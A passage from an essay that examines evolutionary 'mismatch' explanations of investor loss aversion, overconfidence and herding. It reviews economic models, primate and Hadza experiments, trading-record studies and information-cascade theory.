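| One meal to spare | 84% | 14 points | 34 points | 2.5 |

In the model, a loss and a gain matter equally at the threshold. Losses weigh more only for people who can expect to have food to spare, while gains weigh more for hungry people. McDermott and colleagues also argue informally that losses matter more in general, because a single encounter with a predator or poisonous food can be fatal, and few good events help as much as that harms. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the model.

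A λ of about 2 would follow if most of our ancestors usually lived a little above the threshold and their brains settled on a fixed weighting suited to those conditions, instead of adjusting it from day to day. Neither model includes the second assumption, which is also hard to reconcile with the flexible switching that McDermott and colleagues expect selection to favour.

They predict that the effect will be stronger in decisions about life and death than in decisions about money, but the evidence they cite is mixed. In a study by Fagley and Miller, participants took more risks with lives than with money whether the options were described as gains or losses, and the wording affected only the women's choices.

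Other economic models derive an S-shaped curve from the limits of perception. A brain that can distinguish only a limited number of values will make fewer serious mistakes if it is most sensitive in the range where good decisions matter most. In these models, the curve could shift as a person's circumstances change, whereas Brennan and Lo's curve stays tied to subsistence. Loss aversion should then depend on which gains and losses a person has recently experienced.

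### How large the effect is

The most widely used value of λ, 2.25, comes from 25 graduate students. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed the theory in which λ appears, reported it in 1992 as the median from lottery choices that paid no money. Economists still use it in models of financial markets. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

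A 2018 analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated loss aversion at only 1.31. According to Brown and colleagues, the 2018 analysis covered 19 estimates from 17 articles, all published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses. Walasek and his co-authors fitted the same model to each original dataset, while Brown and colleagues used the estimates as published and included surveys, field data and television game shows. Refitting removes differences that come only from each team's choice of model, but 17 articles are a small base of evidence. Zeif and Yechiam report that only six of the 19 estimates showed significant loss aversion.

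Averages of λ also tend to be too high because λ is a ratio. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the reverse, their values are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two people are exact opposites. In Brown and colleagues' data, the median of the reported estimates was 1.69 and the mean was 1.97. Still, about 94 percent of the estimates were above 1, which averaging can't easily explain.

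Gal and Rucker go further and argue that losses, on balance, have no more impact than gains, and that either can weigh more depending on the context. Collins agrees that much of the usual evidence is weak but thinks the case for loss aversion is better in risky bets with substantial stakes. He notes that in Ert and Erev's work, loss aversion tends to appear when refusing the bet is the default, the sums are large, or other bets on the list make a loss stand out. When Ert and Erev removed such features, loss aversion disappeared.

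Zeif and Yechiam also found that loss aversion depends on the stakes. In five studies with 2,001 participants, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. They found no loss aversion for small amounts, a mean λ of 1.16 for losses averaging $40, and a mean λ of 1.54 for larger amounts such as $100. The direction of this effect fits the evolutionary models, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over short distances and gives a λ close to 1 for small bets. But the curve should also be nearly straight over $100 for anyone not close to destitution, so something else must make people cautious at that level.

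### Monkeys, apes and hunter-gatherers

If selection produced loss aversion long ago, related species might share it. The last common ancestor of humans and capuchin monkeys lived roughly 40 million years ago. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos, 2008) describes experiments in which capuchins bought pieces of apple from human traders. One trader showed the monkey one piece and, after payment, added a second piece half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but in 71 percent of their final trades the monkeys chose the trader who sometimes added a piece.

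The monkeys evidently compared what they received with what they had first seen. That alone does not show that losses weigh more than gains, since a liking for bonuses would have the same effect. The evidence for loss aversion comes from a further choice between a trader who showed one piece and gave one and a trader who showed two and always gave one. Here the monkeys avoided the second trader in 79 percent of trades. The experimenters reasoned as follows. In the earlier choice, half a loss (L) on one side and half a gain (G) on the other both pushed the monkeys towards the first trader. In the later choice, only a whole loss did. If the whole loss had the stronger effect, then

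L > ½L + ½G, and so L > G

This relies heavily on a difference of eight percentage points, which was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled the results of all five monkeys. Every monkey also made the two choices in the same order, so the stronger preference could have come from practice.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and proposed instead that the capuchins' choices reflected differences in how long they had to wait for food. Delay explains the later choice well, because removing a piece takes time and the other trader had nothing to remove. It explains the earlier choice less well, since both traders changed the amount half the time. But the argument for L > G needs both results, so if delay explains the later one, the original trading experiments show only that capuchins judge food against what they first saw.

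The reflection effect is not reliable across species either. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) reviews one type of task in which rats choose between a small, certain amount of food and an amount five times larger that arrives only some of the time. When the chance of getting the larger amount is below 20 percent, the smaller one provides more food in total. But when a light that accompanied the food also flashed on trials without food, rats tended to stay with the larger amount, which is the opposite of the caution over gains that the reflection effect predicts.

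Experiments on apes have mostly tested the endowment effect. According to Apicella and colleagues, *Endowment Effects in Chimpanzees* (2007) found that chimpanzees preferred to keep food they already had but showed the opposite tendency with toys. Another team found the effect in great apes other than orangutans for food, but not for tools. In *Evolution and the Expression of Biases*, Jones, Brosnan and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees the chance to trade tools that could be used to get food. The chimpanzees held on to a tool only when they could reach food with it, and not when there was no food or when they could see food but not get it.

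The chimpanzee results fit the mismatch view better than the capuchin results do, because the bias varies with the value of the object. An animal has good reason not to hand over food when it might get nothing in return. Shops and contracts have since made exchange much safer for humans, which would be the kind of change that premise 3 requires. But the chimpanzee experiments do not test whether distrust causes the bias, and a rule for guarding useful objects need not involve a general λ for all losses.

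The most direct test in people comes from the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt and gather in small nomadic camps, own little more than they can carry and share food almost equally. Some camps have regular contact with outsiders through safari tourism, while others are hard to reach. Apicella and colleagues gave 91 adults one of two kinds of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other kind. They did the same with lighters in a separate trial. In isolated camps, people swapped 53 percent of the time, about what would be expected if ownership made no difference. In the camps that tourists visit, near the village of Mangola, they swapped only 25 percent of the time.

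Apicella and colleagues considered whether people more attached to their possessions had moved to Mangola. That seems unlikely, because only 3.8 percent of social ties connected the exposed camps with isolated ones across the lake. Familiarity with the goods doesn't explain the gap well either, since swapping among the isolated camps did not vary with distance from the village. The gap also remained when a coin toss decided who got which item and participants could not hold it before choosing. Apicella and colleagues can't tell which part of the contact mattered, because the exposed Hadza had traded with tourists and had also encountered new goods and new ideas about ownership.

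This is close to the reverse of what the claim predicts. The bias is missing among the people whose way of life most resembles the past environment, and appears among those exposed to markets. Apicella and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile this with the results from other primates. Experimenters train laboratory animals to trade, so the animals may have acquired the bias in the same way as the exposed Hadza. Or the bias may be ancient but suppressed by Hadza customs, under which anyone with two knives soon has to give one away. But if early humans shared as the Hadza do, their customs would have suppressed the bias under the same conditions in which it is supposed to have been useful.

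### Learning from recent gains and losses

The Hadza results suggest that experience can produce at least the endowment effect within a lifetime. Loss aversion in gambles might also come from experience, if people judge a sum by comparing it with other sums they have seen. For someone who has recently seen gains of $10, $20, $30 and $40 and losses of $5, $10, $15 and $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss, but a $20 gain is only the second-smallest gain. This person would probably refuse a 50-50 bet to win or lose $20, even with no fixed tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

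Many experiments present gambles in this lopsided way. Zeif and Yechiam discuss a list of investments, each with an even chance of winning $100 or losing a fixed amount, which is $10, $25, $50 or $100. A person who answered at random would have an average λ of about 3.5 on this list. Someone who judges the losses by their rank, accepting the smaller ones and rejecting the larger ones, also appears loss-averse. The order of the questions also affects λ. In a lottery with a prize of 6, the average λ was 1.59 when losses grew steadily from one question to the next, compared with 1.32 when the same questions came in random order.

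Zeif and Yechiam then changed the list so that the losses ranged from $4 to $8, evenly spread around the $6 prize. The average λ fell to 0.92. Part of that fall comes from the lists themselves, because each allows only certain values of λ, so the averages can differ even if preferences don't. Comparing answers to a question that appeared on both lists is safer. With the lopsided list, 22.8 percent of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, compared with 50.7 percent with the balanced list.

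The surrounding gambles appear to change how people treat the same bet, although these were separate studies with different participants, and half of the second group chose between the lottery and zero instead of accepting or rejecting it. People may also have treated the list like a multiple-choice exam and looked for the best bargain on it, in which case their choices would be poor evidence of how they judge losses in life. Balancing the list also does not remove loss aversion altogether, since λ was 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

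If people learn how heavily to weigh gains and losses from the amounts they encounter, the past environment could be last month rather than the Stone Age, and a shift could be a change of job or a sudden fall in the market. Premise 4 is then the hardest to satisfy, as it is for any learned rule. An investor could stay loss-averse for decades only if they kept encountering many small losses and a wider range of gains in everyday life, or if something other than recent experience caused the loss aversion.

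### What it costs investors

An investor who weighs losses heavily does worse by checking often. Suppose a person with λ = 2 is offered the coin toss that pays $150 or costs $100 three times. If they judge each toss separately, it is worth −$25 to them and they refuse all three. If they look only at the total after three tosses, they could gain $450 (one chance in eight), gain $200 (three in eight), lose $50 (three in eight) or lose $300 (one in eight). Weighted by probability, the gains come to $131.25 and the losses to $56.25, which λ doubles to $112.50. The series is therefore worth $18.75 to them, and they accept it.

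Economists call the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking "myopic loss aversion". Shares resemble the coin toss in that they fall on many days but have risen over most long periods. Someone who looks at their savings every day sees many losses and may decide to hold few shares, which would leave them with considerably less money after 30 years. Benartzi and Thaler used this idea in 1995 to explain why shares had out-earned bonds by more than ordinary risk seemed to justify. If investors find shares unpleasant to hold, they will buy them only at prices low enough to promise a high return.

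The reflection effect causes a different problem. Suppose a trader has lost $10,000 and can either stop or continue with an even chance of recovering everything or losing $25,000 in total. Continuing costs another $2,500 on average, but it offers the only chance of avoiding a loss. Brennan and Lo describe this "doubling down" as common among inexperienced traders, and the old Wall Street advice to cut losses and let gains run is meant to counter it. A high λ would make the trader turn down good bets, but it would not cause doubling down, because both options involve only losses or zero and λ cancels out.

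Premise 5 therefore holds for many investors, who could do better by checking less often or setting a limit on losses in advance. Premise 3 holds for those with reasonable savings, because a bad month in the market does not bring them closer to starvation the way a bad month of hunting might have for a forager. For a family with no savings, a loss can still mean going without food or losing their home, so weighing it heavily is not a misfire.

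The first two premises are much weaker. The models show that having a minimum needed for survival could favour the reflection effect, but they produce a λ above 1 only for people living some way above that minimum, and nobody has shown that early humans typically did. The capuchin evidence for λ is thin, and the Hadza results are evidence against the endowment effect being old and universal. On premise 4, caution about large losses persists in many experiments, but caution about small ones often disappears when the gambles are balanced, and experienced traders can lose the endowment effect. An investor's loss aversion may well be costly, but the case that it once helped our ancestors rests mostly on models.

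## Overconfidence

Loss aversion makes investors too cautious, yet many also trade far more than is good for them, and economists often attribute this excess trading to overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that the word covers. Overestimation means thinking one did better than one did, like a student who got three quiz questions right and believes he got five. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among other people. Overprecision means being too sure one is right. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the answers to questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

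The first two errors often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and the reverse happens on easy tasks. Moore and Healy explain that people know their own scores imperfectly and know even less about other people's. Suppose everyone in a class expects to score 5 out of 10, and the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9. A student who senses that she did very well may put part of this down to luck and guess that she scored 8. She has less to go on for her classmates, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, at 7, say. She has underestimated herself and still wrongly thinks she beat the class. If the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1, the same reasoning leads her to guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others.

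In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves an average chance of only 6 percent of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. This is hard to explain if selection gave people a general habit of overrating themselves against rivals, because the habit should appear in hard contests too. Overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, is more persistent than overestimating one's performance or one's rank against others.

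### Why most drivers can reasonably rate themselves above average

The best-known evidence for overplacement comes from surveys. In one by Ola Svenson, 77 percent of Swedish participants rated themselves safer drivers than the median. Only half of any group can be above its median, so many of them seem to have been wrong about themselves. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue that such figures are consistent with people using their information correctly.

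An example from their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), shows how. A third of drivers are skilled and never have an accident. Another third are average, with a 40 percent chance of an accident in a given period, and the rest are poor, with an 80 percent chance. Drivers don't know at first which kind they are. After one period, 60 percent of them have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each of these drivers has a 5/9 chance of being skilled, a 3/9 chance of being average and a 1/9 chance of being poor. Their expected risk of an accident is about 22 percent, compared with 40 percent for the whole population. So 60 percent of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably better than average.

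Benoît and Dubra claim only that a majority ranking itself above the median can't establish overconfidence, not that people are free of it. Using stronger tests in two experiments with easy quizzes, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) did find more overplacement than rational people with a good understanding of the quizzes could have shown. Moore and Healy would expect overplacement on easy quizzes.

### A contest over a resource

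In 2011, the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler offered an explanation for why selection would favour a mistaken belief about oneself. In their model, two rivals want the same resource, worth *r*, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c* in the fight, and the stronger gets the resource. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. The rivals see each other's strength imperfectly, and each claims the resource if it believes itself the stronger. An overconfident individual overrates its own strength and so claims more often.

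Someone with no idea who is stronger has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth r/2 − c on average. Claiming is then worthwhile whenever r exceeds 2c, even against a rival who is certain to fight. If the rival might not fight, claiming can be worthwhile for smaller prizes too.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates the advantage. The prize is worth 10, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 2. Each rival has a 75 percent chance of judging correctly who is stronger. An unbiased individual claims the prize only when it judges itself the stronger, while an overconfident one always claims it. Against an unbiased rival, the overconfident individual averages 9.5 when it is stronger, because the weaker rival wrongly challenges it a quarter of the time. When it is weaker, it averages 1, because the stronger rival wrongly stays out a quarter of the time and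 leaves it the prize. If it is stronger in half of cases, its overall average is 5.25. An unbiased individual in the same position would average 3.69, because it sometimes avoids fights it would have won and gives up prizes that nobody would have contested.

| Cost of a fight | Unbiased against unbiased | Overconfident against unbiased | Unbiased against overconfident | Overconfident against overconfident |
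|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.69 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 3.25 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −3.00 |

When a fight costs 2, overconfidence does better against both kinds of rival and takes over the population, although the average payoff then falls from 3.69 to 3.00. When a fight costs 6, overconfidence does better only while it is rare. When a fight costs 8, the same overconfidence does worse against both kinds of rival. Shrinking the prize has the same effect as raising the cost of a fight, since only the ratio of prize to cost matters.

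Overconfidence is an advantage only when rivals are unsure who is stronger. If both could always tell, and a fight cost 2, then against an unbiased rival an unbiased individual would average 5 and an overconfident one only 4. The threshold at which overconfidence evolves depends on how the model treats errors. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in the original model, overconfidence evolves when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight if errors take only two values, and more than 0.7 times if they vary continuously.

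### The cheaper of two mistakes

Error management theory, developed by the psychologist Martie Haselton and others, applies similar reasoning to many other biases. According to the theory, when one of two possible mistakes is more harmful than the other, selection favours a tendency to make the less harmful one. Manufacturers set smoke alarms to go off too easily because a false alarm over burnt toast does far less harm than a missed fire. Likewise, a person loses very little by mistaking a stick for a snake but may die by mistaking a snake for a stick.

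The size of the tendency follows from the costs. If missing a snake is *z* times as costly as a false alarm, it pays to jump back whenever the probability of a snake exceeds 1/(1 + z). With equal costs, this threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 25 percent if a miss costs three times as much and to 1 percent if it costs 99 times as much. Small differences in cost therefore change behaviour a great deal. (The same arithmetic favours guessing in a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, whether a student or an AI system is taking it.)

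But this calculation doesn't require a false belief. Suppose 2 percent of snake-shaped things are snakes, and a walker who knows this jumps whenever the chance of a snake exceeds 1 percent. The walker will jump every time and be wrong 98 percent of the time, despite having accurate beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010) make this point in *The Subtleties of Error Management* with an example about approaching strangers in a bar, and accuse the theory's supporters of confusing biased behaviour with biased belief. If selection acts on what people do, it can produce bold behaviour either by making them overestimate their chances or by lowering the probability at which they act.

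The objection applies directly to the contest. An unbiased individual who judges itself the weaker still has a 25 percent chance of being the stronger. When a fight costs 2, claiming would earn it about 3.1 on average against an unbiased rival, so staying out is a mistake. The mistake comes from its rule of claiming only when it is more likely than not to win, not from its belief. An individual with accurate beliefs and a lower threshold would claim as often as the overconfident one. It would also do better if costs varied, because it would back down when a fight cost 8.

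In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) also find that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict are incomplete. They accept that a biased belief can be optimal, but think a theory of such beliefs may have to explain how the mechanisms that control behaviour came to be limited. McKay and Efferson likewise argue that a false belief can be useful only if something prevents an accurate one. Their example is a person listening to an approaching object. It is best to estimate its arrival time accurately and get ready early. Erring towards expecting the object too soon is better only if the brain cannot estimate accurately.

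Johnson and colleagues partly concede this, noting that overconfident individuals in the model behave exactly like fully informed rational ones who add a suitable premium for risk. They reply that real brains lack the information and processing power for this, and that a biased belief may take less processing or be faster to act on. It might also have been easier to evolve from what was already there. A better design might exist, but if every intermediate step towards it reduced survival, selection could not have reached it.

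These are possible, but Johnson and colleagues do not show that a false belief uses fewer resources or works faster than a low threshold. Their own example counts against the idea, since a smoke alarm has no beliefs and manages its errors with only a threshold.

An experiment could separate the two only if accurate and biased beliefs led to different choices. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people guessed whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit or a miss. The participants guessed as if they expected streaks, although each item was as random as a fair coin toss. Their guesses don't necessarily reveal their beliefs, even though both kinds of mistake cost the same. Every way of guessing earns the same on average in such a sequence, so people who knew it was random could have made the same guesses. McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences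 that tend to alternate, in which expecting streaks would lose money.

### Optimism that leads to inaction

In *Born to be Biased?* (2017), the philosopher Anneli Jefferson doubts that the evidence fits error management, even if one grants that a biased belief might be useful. She considers unrealistic optimism, the tendency to expect a better future than the facts support. A false alarm about a snake leads directly to a jump, so one can work out its consequences. But a person who thinks they are unlikely to be mugged might be taking precautions or might see no need for any, and the belief could be useful in the first case and dangerous in the second.

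Some of the evidence points to the dangerous case. During an influenza outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students reported weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. Optimism can also increase the cost of failure, as when the founder of a doomed business keeps putting money into it. (Jefferson also mentions a study of HIV-positive men in which optimism went with healthier behaviour, so the health evidence is not all on one side.)

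Her other argument is that optimism varies with factors that have no obvious connection to the cost of trying and failing. Error management theory predicts that optimism will depend on the costs and benefits of acting. In the studies Jefferson reviews, people become less optimistic when they have more information or expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike them.

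A defender of the theory could answer that optimism evolved for immediate problems, where the costs and benefits were clear, and now also affects predictions about distant events. Jefferson accepts that someone could develop this argument, but it would need evidence that people do respond to costs in immediate problems. It would also be narrower than the usual version of the theory, which covers modern goals such as success at college.

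### What trading records show

Stock trading provides better data on the costs of overconfidence than most of these examples. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year. The average household, which turned over 75 percent of its shares annually, earned 16.4 percent, and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. At these rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 in the account of a very active trader.

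Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence can explain this, since people who overrate their information will see more reasons to trade. But the accounts record people's trades, not their beliefs, so the objection to the evolutionary models applies here too. Some households may have traded for fun, as others go to a casino, knowing roughly what it would cost them.

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, also measured beliefs. They asked clients of a Dutch bank how their 2019 returns compared with those of other clients, and matched the answers of 1,479 of them to their accounts. On average, these investors placed themselves at the 55.7th percentile and were actually at the 54.7th, so as a group they barely overplaced themselves. But those who rated themselves higher traded more, even among investors with the same actual rank.

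The more confident investors differed partly in how they had sold. Among investors with the same actual rank, each additional share sold at a gain rather than a loss was associated with a self-rating about 0.36 percentage points higher. The effect is small, but it suggests one way investors could become overconfident. They tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit known as the disposition effect. Someone with five winners and five losers who sells four winners and one loser has a record of four successes and one failure, even though the whole portfolio did no better than break even.

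To test whether this record causes the confidence, Gödker and colleagues had 301 people pick shares in a computer game. The computer then sold shares from each portfolio, choosing winners for one group and losers for the other wherever possible. All participants could see how their unsold shares were doing. The two groups picked almost the same number of good shares, 5.80 and 5.76 on average, but the people whose winners the computer had sold were more confident of beating others in another round. They also believed they had picked more good shares than they had. In a second experiment, people who had mainly realized gains then bought more risky shares than those who had mainly realized losses.

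### Learning to be overconfident

Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, had already proposed that traders acquire overconfidence from experience. In their model, a trader starts out not knowing his ability and infers it from his successes and failures, but takes too much credit for the successes. His expected overconfidence grows early in his career and shrinks later as he learns more about his ability.

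A hypothetical example shows why overconfidence rises and then falls. Suppose half of all traders are skilled and predict correctly 80 percent of the time, while the rest are right half the time. By Bayes' rule, each correct prediction should multiply a trader's odds of being skilled by 1.6, and each wrong one should multiply them by 0.4. A trader who takes too much credit for correct predictions multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 1.6. After five correct predictions and five wrong ones, he thinks he has a 25 percent chance of being skilled, though the evidence supports only 10 percent. After 20 of each, his estimate is about 1 percent, and his error has almost disappeared.

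Early luck makes overconfidence worse. One in eight unskilled traders will get their first three predictions right and will then be 89 percent sure they are skilled. Traders who start badly may give up, which would leave a market with a larger share of lucky traders than chance alone would produce.

The disposition effect produces overconfidence without this bias towards taking credit. Gödker and colleagues' investors could weigh each realized gain and loss correctly and still become overconfident, because they ignore losses they have not yet realized. Even fully rational learning may not correct misplaced confidence. Lemoine (2018) shows mathematically that, when effort and ability reinforce each other, rational learners become overconfident on average if working harder makes their results variable enough, and underconfident otherwise.

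### Which past environment matters

The past environment in Johnson and Fowler's model would be an ancestral one, where prizes were worth more than the harm risked in fighting for them and rivals sometimes gave way. An investor who buys a share has no such rival to scare off. They buy at the market price and pay trading costs however bold they feel. That would be the kind of shift premise 3 requires. But nobody has measured what people stood to gain or lose in ancestral contests, and the same conditions would have favoured a low threshold for claiming a prize just as much as an inflated belief in one's own ability.

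The evidence for learning is better, because researchers can observe and manipulate a trader's record. Here the past environment may be the trader's first few years. Someone who starts in a rising market makes money by buying boldly, concludes that they are skilled, and loses money when the market falls. Gervais and Odean's model implies that this overconfidence should fade with experience, so the account is hard to reconcile with premise 4 unless something renews the confidence. The disposition effect could do that, because investors who hold on to losing investments keep those losses out of their record until they sell.

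Still, a change in the market can't be the whole explanation. Shares did very well from 1991 to 1996, yet the households that traded most fell far behind.

The investors may have been applying a rule from ordinary life, where counting successes and failures is usually a sensible way to judge ability. Gödker and colleagues compare it to judging a sports team by its wins and losses. This works for a team because every match ends and every defeat counts, but an investor can leave a loss out of the count by holding on to the share.

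## Herding

An overconfident investor trusts her own information too much, while an investor who herds trusts it too little. Herding is hard to identify from the outside, though, because investors may all buy the same shares in the same month for four quite different reasons:

- They have an inherited tendency to copy the people around them.
- They reason that earlier buyers probably knew something, and this outweighs what each of them knows privately. Economists call this an information cascade.
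- They want to protect their reputations, and being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong in company.
- They pay no attention to each other and react alike to the same news.

Only an inherited tendency to copy fits Lo's claim directly, because it could have persisted after it stopped being useful. In a cascade, copying is a person's best response to the evidence. A manager who copies to keep his job is getting what he wants. People who react alike to news are not copying each other, although an old rule could still explain their reaction.

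### How two choices can mislead a crowd

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can all settle on the same mistake. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as an investment, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal about it and sees what everyone before them chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

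Suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that both have invested, but her own signal is bad. Ann and Bob would both invest 59.5 percent of the time if the investment were good and 19.5 percent of the time if it were bad, so their choices favour a good investment by about 3.05 to 1. Carol's signal favours a bad one by 7 to 3. Together these give odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a 57 percent chance, that the investment is good, so Carol should invest despite her signal. She would also have invested with a good signal, so the next person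 learns nothing from her choice and faces the same evidence she did, as does everyone later in the queue.

The same steps can make a crowd settle on the wrong choice. Ann and Bob both choose wrongly if both their signals are wrong (9 percent of cases), or if only Ann's is wrong and the coin flip leads Bob to copy her (10.5 percent). In another 21 percent of cases they choose differently, and Carol decides as if she were first. The crowd eventually settles on the right choice about 75 percent of the time, however many people join it. Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 70 percent of the time, so watching others helps only a little. A majority vote among 11 people who each followed their own signal would be right 92 percent of the time.

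Overconfidence can make the crowd more likely to be right. In an example from the 2021 review, Bob slightly overrates his own signal, so he follows it when he ought to toss a coin. His choice then reveals his signal. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, this raises the crowd's chance of ending up right from 75 to about 81 percent.

Cascades also break easily, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. A public warning as reliable as one private signal would be enough to make people use their own signals again. Even the possibility that conditions have changed can have this effect. In an example from the review, 100 people have chosen, and there is then a 5 percent chance that the better option has switched. The next person goes back to their own signal, and the crowd ends up reversing its choice a little over 9 percent of the time. If conditions may change at any step,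 old information becomes less reliable and cascades are temporary. Premise 4 therefore tends to fail for cascades, since people who suspect a shift stop copying.

Moving prices are another obstacle to cascades in financial markets. In the model, investing costs everyone the same. Suppose instead that a share will be worth $1 if the company is good and nothing if it is bad, and that its price rises to 75 cents after Ann and Bob buy, in line with the new odds. With a bad signal, Carol values the share at 57 cents and sells. With a good one, she values it at 88 cents and buys. Her choice again reveals her signal, so no cascade starts. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* surveys models in which cascades arise in financial markets anyway, though it notes that one might expect prices to prevent herding.

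According to the 2021 review, Alevy, Haigh and List found in experiments that professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. That alone doesn't show a bias, because Carol also follows Ann and Bob when they are wrong, and she is reasoning correctly. Evidence of a bias would have to show people copying when the odds favour their own information.

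Reputation gives professionals a further reason to copy. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a manager may imitate an earlier one to seem more able, a motive that Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish from cascades. If able managers tend to reach the same conclusion, clients are more likely to blame a manager's losses on bad luck rather than incompetence when his colleagues made the same choice. The clients may do worse as a result, but copying still works for the manager, so his rule has not misfired. Changing how clients judge managers would probably alter his behaviour faster than teaching him about bias.

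### When copying pays

Copying spares people the effort and danger of finding things out for themselves. *Model 18*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, gives the example of eating the mushrooms that a healthy neighbour eats instead of testing unknown ones. It describes a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which copiers spread because they avoid that effort and danger, until the population settles into a mix of copiers and people who learn for themselves. This mixed population does no better on average than one with no copiers. Deffner and McElreath explain that the value of copying depends strongly on how many others do it.

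A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The right behaviour yields 10 points, and working it out uses up 3, so people who learn for themselves always net 7. Copiers skip that effort and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a 10 percent chance that conditions change and make every old behaviour worthless. A lone copier among learners is right 90 percent of the time and averages 9 points. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be several generations out of date. When copiers make up about 74 percent of the population, they are right only 70 percent of the time and average 7 points, the same as the learners and the same as everyone got before copying appeared.

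Rogers's copiers blindly choose whom to copy, which people rarely do. *Why Copy Others?* (2010), by Luke Rendell and colleagues, reports a computer tournament in which entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated individuals. Their world had 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an individual could discover a new behaviour, observe someone else's, or use one it already knew and collect the payoff. Strategies that earned more left more descendants.

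Strategies that copied heavily did remarkably well, even when observing took as much effort as discovering. Individuals tended to use the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out most of the bad ones before others could copy them. The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by copying and took account of how old its information was. This precaution makes sense in a changing world and resembles what keeps a rational crowd from staying in an outdated cascade. A tendency to copy need not fail when the environment changes if it comes with a tendency to distrust old information.

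### Conformity and collapse

Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson's 2009 simulation is the most direct model of how copying fails. The science writer Dan Jones describes it in *Conformists may kill civilizations* (2009). Individuals either learn for themselves or copy the majority, which takes less effort, and selection acts on these ways of learning. The environment follows red noise, meaning that most of its variation comes in large, infrequent changes.

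During the long quiet periods, conformists do better than individuals who spend effort on learning, who become rare or disappear. The population's behaviour then stops following the environment because, as Whitehead puts it in Dalhousie University's *Conformity kills* (2010), nobody is paying attention to it. This does no harm until a large change makes the common behaviour wrong for everyone at once. The population may then collapse or die out.

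The simplified version of Rogers's model shows how a stable environment makes a population vulnerable to change. If the chance of change per generation falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, copiers settle at about 98 percent of the population instead of 74 percent. When the environment changes, all the copiers behave incorrectly. If the proportions stayed fixed and nothing else changed, half the population would be behaving correctly again by the third generation in the variable environment, but only by the thirtieth in the stable one. The average payoff before the change is 7 in both environments, so it can't be used to tell which population is more vulnerable.

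Conformity in Whitehead and Richerson's simulation can meet all five premises. Selection produces it, it does well because conditions are stable, the stability ends, the conformists keep copying, and they would do better by learning for themselves. Premise 3 is complicated, however, by the fact that large changes were part of this environment from the start. They were so rare that selection fitted the population to the latest stable period rather than to the whole history. This kind of mismatch may be more common than one caused by an unprecedented change.

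Brennan and Lo's model seems to imply the opposite. They note that selection can make individuals appear to herd without communicating, as it does when each individual's luck is independent of the others'. Under shared risk, however, they expect populations whose members all act alike to die out. The two models are compatible if disasters are rare, because conformity can then take over between disasters, and selection against it comes too late to save the population.

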